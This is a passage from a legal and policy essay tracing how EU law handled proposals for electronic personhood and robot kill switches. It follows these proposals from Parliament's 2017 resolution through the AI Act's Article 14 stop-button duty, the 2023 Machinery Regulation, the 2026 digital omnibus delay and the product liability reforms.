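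A legislature could create electronic persons, because a legal person is just an "autonomous centre of legal relations" (Negri 2021), and nothing in that definition requires a mind. Whether it should create them depends on what purpose they would serve. A company lets many people pool their money, own things together and carry on a business when individual members leave. Nevejans doubted that an electronic person would do anything comparable. She argued that if a human acts for the robot, the status is a roundabout way of applying the law to that human, and that if no human does, the law is treating a machine with no will of its own as a legal actor.

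Legal scholars who favour a limited status argue that it would make compensation easier to claim. Responsibility for a robot may be spread among a programmer, a manufacturer, an owner and a trainer, and a victim may spend years finding out which of them to sue. If the robot were an electronic person, the victim would have one defendant and one registered fund, and the contributors could settle their shares afterwards. Some of these scholars point to Roman law, under which a master could set aside property for an enslaved person to trade with, and creditors could usually claim only up to its value. This limit encouraged trade, but creditors bore any losses above it.

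Victims would benefit from having a single defendant, but a fund they could sue directly would also provide one. The ROSE project (2016), a Finnish research project on robots and society, had already observed that compulsory insurance, compensation funds and public registration numbers work without electronic persons. The case for personhood is stronger in contract law, where a trading partner might want to know whether an agreement negotiated by software binds anyone. But ordinary law can treat the software's offer as an offer from the firm that uses it.

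### A person with a kill switch

Parliament's resolution asked designers to include kill switches in robots and also raised the possibility of making robots electronic persons. These ideas would contradict each other if electronic persons had human rights. Nevejans thought a robot might claim, among other rights, a right not to be destroyed, which would be hard to reconcile with a switch that any bystander could press.

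Company law shows how a robot could be a legal person and still have a kill switch. Shareholders can vote to dissolve a company, and a court can wind it up against their wishes, but the company continues to exist while a liquidator sells its assets and pays as many of its debts as possible. Similarly, pressing the switch could stop the machine while the electronic person and its fund continued to exist, much as a company continues to exist after its factory closes. If the electronic person ended with the machine, an owner could scrap a robot after an accident and leave the victim with nobody to claim against. The law would therefore have to keep the fund open until all claims were settled.

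The kill switch complicates the idea that a robot alone should be liable for damage. A person who can stop a robot has some control over it, and courts commonly hold people responsible for dangers they could have controlled. If the courier firm's supervisor sees the delivery robot heading for the cyclist and does not press the switch, it would be strange to blame only the robot. This fits the risk management approach that Delvaux preferred.

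### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Work on the idea has continued since Parliament lost interest in it. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) published a reply to someone working on a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. Bryson recommended the 2017 article, along with newer work on whether people collaborate with the things they design and on moral agency in bureaucracies. Bryson also claimed in the reply that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, but did not defend this very broad claim there.

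Bryson also argues, independently of that claim, that if the law gave responsibility to anything a firm can manufacture and copy quickly, that thing would become "just a vector of power for capital". For example, a firm with 1,000 delivery robots could register 1,000 electronic persons, each with a fund of €200,000. The funds would hold €200 million in total, but a cyclist with a €500,000 claim could collect from only one of them. A common fund, which Parliament included in option (d), would solve this problem, but it would also remove most of the reason for treating each robot as a separate person.

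Some legal scholars now defend a distinct status for robots by comparison with medical law. They accept that EU law treats AI systems as products, but do not think this settles the question. Advances in medicine have led legal systems to give limited recognition to human life before birth and to people after death, which shows that the law can recognise a status between full person and thing. But the law created those kinds of status to protect human beings, and a robot's status would need a different justification. Parliament's justification in 2017 was compensation for victims, which insurance and strict liability can provide without giving robots a distinct status.

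## What later EU law took up and what it dropped

The Commission replied to Parliament in May 2017, in a document listed as SP(2017)310 on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files. It declined to create an agency for robotics and AI and proposed an advisory body instead. It also pointed to reviews of the Product Liability Directive and the Machinery Directive. The resolution did little to prompt the product liability review, because the Commission had opened its public consultation on 10 January 2017, two days before the Legal Affairs Committee voted on Delvaux's report. The Commission never proposed the directive on civil law rules for robots that Parliament had asked for.

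### From a checklist to a legal duty

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from industry, universities and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with a trial checklist for developers at the end. In the checklist, the group asked developers whether they had provided "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation" where needed, and whether this stopped the process entirely, stopped part of it, or handed control to a human. The group kept the stop-button question in its revised checklist of July 2020. Both checklists were voluntary.

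Parliament returned to the subject on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on the ethics of AI (2020/2012(INL)) that passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. This time it annexed the full text of a regulation for the Commission to propose. Anyone who developed, deployed or used high-risk AI would have had to make sure that people could regain full control when needed, "including through the altering or halting of those technologies". The demand now covered software without a body as well as robots, and it allowed for remedies short of a full stop, such as limiting a robot's speed. But this was another request under Article 225, so it bound no developer and had no starting date.

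The duty became law with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14(4)(e), available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it come "to a halt in a safe state".

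The Commission's proposed wording ended at "similar procedure". In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament added a reference to a safe state and an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or impair the system's performance. After negotiations with the Council, the final text kept the reference to a safe state but dropped the exception.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider can build the control into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider that ignores its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower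 of the two limits applies.

### The kill switch and the stop button compared

Article 14 of the AI Act settles two points that the Charter on Robotics left open. It gives the stop control to the people assigned to oversight, and it requires that the system be able to halt in a safe state. A care robot holding a patient in the air therefore can't have a stop button that simply cuts the power.

The AI Act is not much stricter about exceptions. Providers must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument, as "reasonable design objectives" did in 2017. But an authority can now reject the provider's argument and impose a fine.

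The two texts also differ in scope, since the Charter covered robots generally and Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A hotel's robot receptionist would probably not count as high-risk, while many of the systems that do are software rather than robots. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses loan applicants, alongside AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

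A safe state is harder to define for software of this kind. If a recruiter stops a CV-sorting program halfway through a batch, the remaining applications should presumably wait for a human reader rather than be rejected by default. Stopping the program does not help applicants it has already rejected, so the recruiter also needs the power in Article 14(4)(d) to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. This power is the closest the AI Act comes to the Charter's principle of reversibility, although it covers reversing a decision and not the physical consequences of an action.

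Later EU law dropped the opt-out. Under Article 14, the recruiter can stop the program but the job applicant cannot, and a patient has no right to switch off a surgical robot. The nearest equivalent in EU law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people refuse, with exceptions, to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU adopted that rule in April 2016, before Delvaux published her draft.

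### Autonomous machines

Most physical robots fall under machinery law, which the EU has also rewritten. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and keeps the emergency stop, with much the same technical requirements. It applies from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers, including firms that build machines for their own use, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

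The regulation adds a supervisory function for mobile machines that work autonomously, such as driverless warehouse vehicles and field robots. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm machinery industry association CEMA, explains that the robot must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, places the requirement in section 3.2.4 of Annex III and describes it as safe remote stopping. Under that section, the supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to run while the function is inactive.

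The supervisor can be elsewhere, unlike someone using a switch on the robot's body, and the alerts are meant to draw attention to a danger in time. However, one supervisor may be watching many machines, and a remote stop depends on a working connection. The rule that the machine cannot run without the supervisory function is a sensible answer to the connection problem, as long as the machine halts safely when the connection fails.

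If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, the manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. This requirement resembles Parliament's 2017 guarantee of human control "at all times", but it gives engineers something more definite to build. If machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also have an outside body assess the machine instead of certifying it alone.

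Some of the useful provisions were already in the 2006 directive. Under the lifting rules, for example, manufacturers must make sure that a load, which can be a person, does not fall freely when the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine, so if the care robot counts as machinery, its arms must not drop the patient. The European Union also kept most of the old exclusions, including the one for many household appliances, so a robot vacuum cleaner generally needs neither an emergency stop nor a supervisor under this law.

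### The delay of 2026

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and a year later to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Less than a month before the first date, the EU adopted an amending law known as the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

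It also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. Manufacturers had complained of overlapping rules, and the European Union moved the machinery regulation to a part of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's design duties and apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the change, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That will be true if the Commission writes the requirements on time and includes an equivalent of the stop button.

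As of December 2026, the timetable for different products is as follows.

| Product | Duty to provide a stop | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot arm | Emergency stop | Already in force; new regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| Driverless warehouse vehicle | Emergency stop, plus remote stop by a supervisor | Emergency stop already in force; remote stop from 20 January 2027 |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Stop button or similar procedure under Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
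| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | Stop button or similar procedure under Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | Further requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The entry for surgical robots could still change. The omnibus lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

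Older designs may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the same rule applies to later units of the same type and model. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can still sell that version in 2029 without adding a stop control. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

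The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Article 14 does not state how quickly a system must stop or how to test the control, so providers need standards for such details. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described standards for testing human oversight as still under development at CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and at their international counterparts. In the omnibus of July 2026, the legislators still referred to the "delayed availability of standards" and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates.

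Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change. For machinery, whether this criticism holds depends on the Commission's new requirements. If they closely match Article 14, manufacturers will have the same duty under a different law.

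### Liability without electronic persons

Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons in October 2020, on the same day it adopted the ethics resolution. In a separate resolution on liability (2020/2014(INL)), passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, Parliament stated that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It reasoned that harm caused by AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting the warning about human control and survival from Delvaux's draft.

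Parliament again annexed a draft regulation. It would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and required them to have insurance. Operators of other systems would have escaped liability if they could show they were not at fault. The draft would have capped strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The cap for death or injury is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution, in which Parliament opposed limiting damages for personal injury merely because a robot had caused it.

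The Commission chose a weaker instrument, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. An injured person would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review.

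One provision of the proposal would have connected liability with the stop control by letting a claimant rely on a user's failure to suspend or interrupt a high-risk system when the AI Act required it. Suppose the delivery robot that knocked down a cyclist had counted as such a system. If the courier firm had known the robot was dangerous and kept it running, the cyclist could have used that failure to establish fault, and the court could then have presumed a causal link between the fault and the robot's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. National courts can still treat a failure to stop a robot as negligence, but without the common European presumption.

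The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. It covers software as well as physical goods, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

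This largely solves the problem Parliament described in 2017. The maker of the delivery robot could no longer defend itself just by showing that the sensors, brakes and original software worked as designed. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the cyclist would only have to show that one was likely, and the court would presume the defect unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

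Some of the gap remains because manufacturers in most member states can still avoid liability for defects that were undiscoverable at the time. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so if a neighbour's warehouse robot destroyed a business's stock, the business would have to rely on national law. The EU did not adopt the compulsory robot insurance or the compensation fund that Parliament recommended in 2017.

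### The register and the agency

The AI Act includes a public database of high-risk systems, which resembles the register Parliament wanted. Parliament's registration numbers would have linked each robot to a fund. Under the AI Act, providers register a system once, however many copies they sell, and the entry is not linked to a fund. The duty to register covers the uses listed in Annex III but not AI in products such as surgical robots, so the database will contain many recruitment and credit systems and few robots.

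The Commission set up an AI Office in January 2024 within its own services, not as a separate agency. The Office provides expertise, as Parliament had wanted, but it also enforces the law, and the omnibus extended its powers. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can inspect business premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. To compel a company to cooperate, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It deals mostly with general-purpose AI models, not robots.

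### Documented influence and resemblance

Parliament continued to cite the 2017 resolution, in the opening lines of its February 2019 resolution *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* and at the start of both October 2020 resolutions. These citations prove that the drafters knew the text, but not that they borrowed from it.

The AI Act's recitals do not mention the 2017 resolution. They cite the expert group's 2019 guidelines and the October 2020 ethics resolution, the latter as Parliament's request for the protection of ethical principles. A general demand for ethical rules and human control therefore passed indirectly from the 2017 resolution to the AI Act, through the 2020 one, but the wording of the stop clause appears to have a different source. The expert group had asked about a "stop button or procedure", and two years later the Commission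 wrote "'stop' button or a similar procedure". Neither used the Charter's terms, "opt-out mechanisms" and "kill switches", though members of the expert group may well have read the Charter, since the press had made its kill switches famous.

The case that Parliament influenced machinery law is weaker still. The EU's first Machinery Directive, adopted in 1989, already required emergency stops. Recital 12 of the 2023 regulation justifies covering AI and robotics by citing a February 2020 Commission report that found gaps in product safety law. The recital describes machines that learn, adapt and become more autonomous, much as Parliament had described smart robots, but anyone writing about such machines would probably use similar words.

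The 2017 resolution's influence is easiest to document in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which failed. The Commission presented it partly as a response to Parliament's 2020 resolution on liability, which cited the 2017 one. The Product Liability Directive, which became law, came out of a review that the Commission had begun before the 2017 vote. Its rule on products that learn closely matches Parliament's concern, but product liability lawyers had the same concern.

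Later EU documents rejected the idea of electronic personhood. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the expert group that had asked developers about a stop button urged policymakers not to give legal personality to AI systems or robots. Parliament declared in 2020 that AI systems do not require legal personality, which it probably would not have needed to say if it had not raised the possibility three years earlier.
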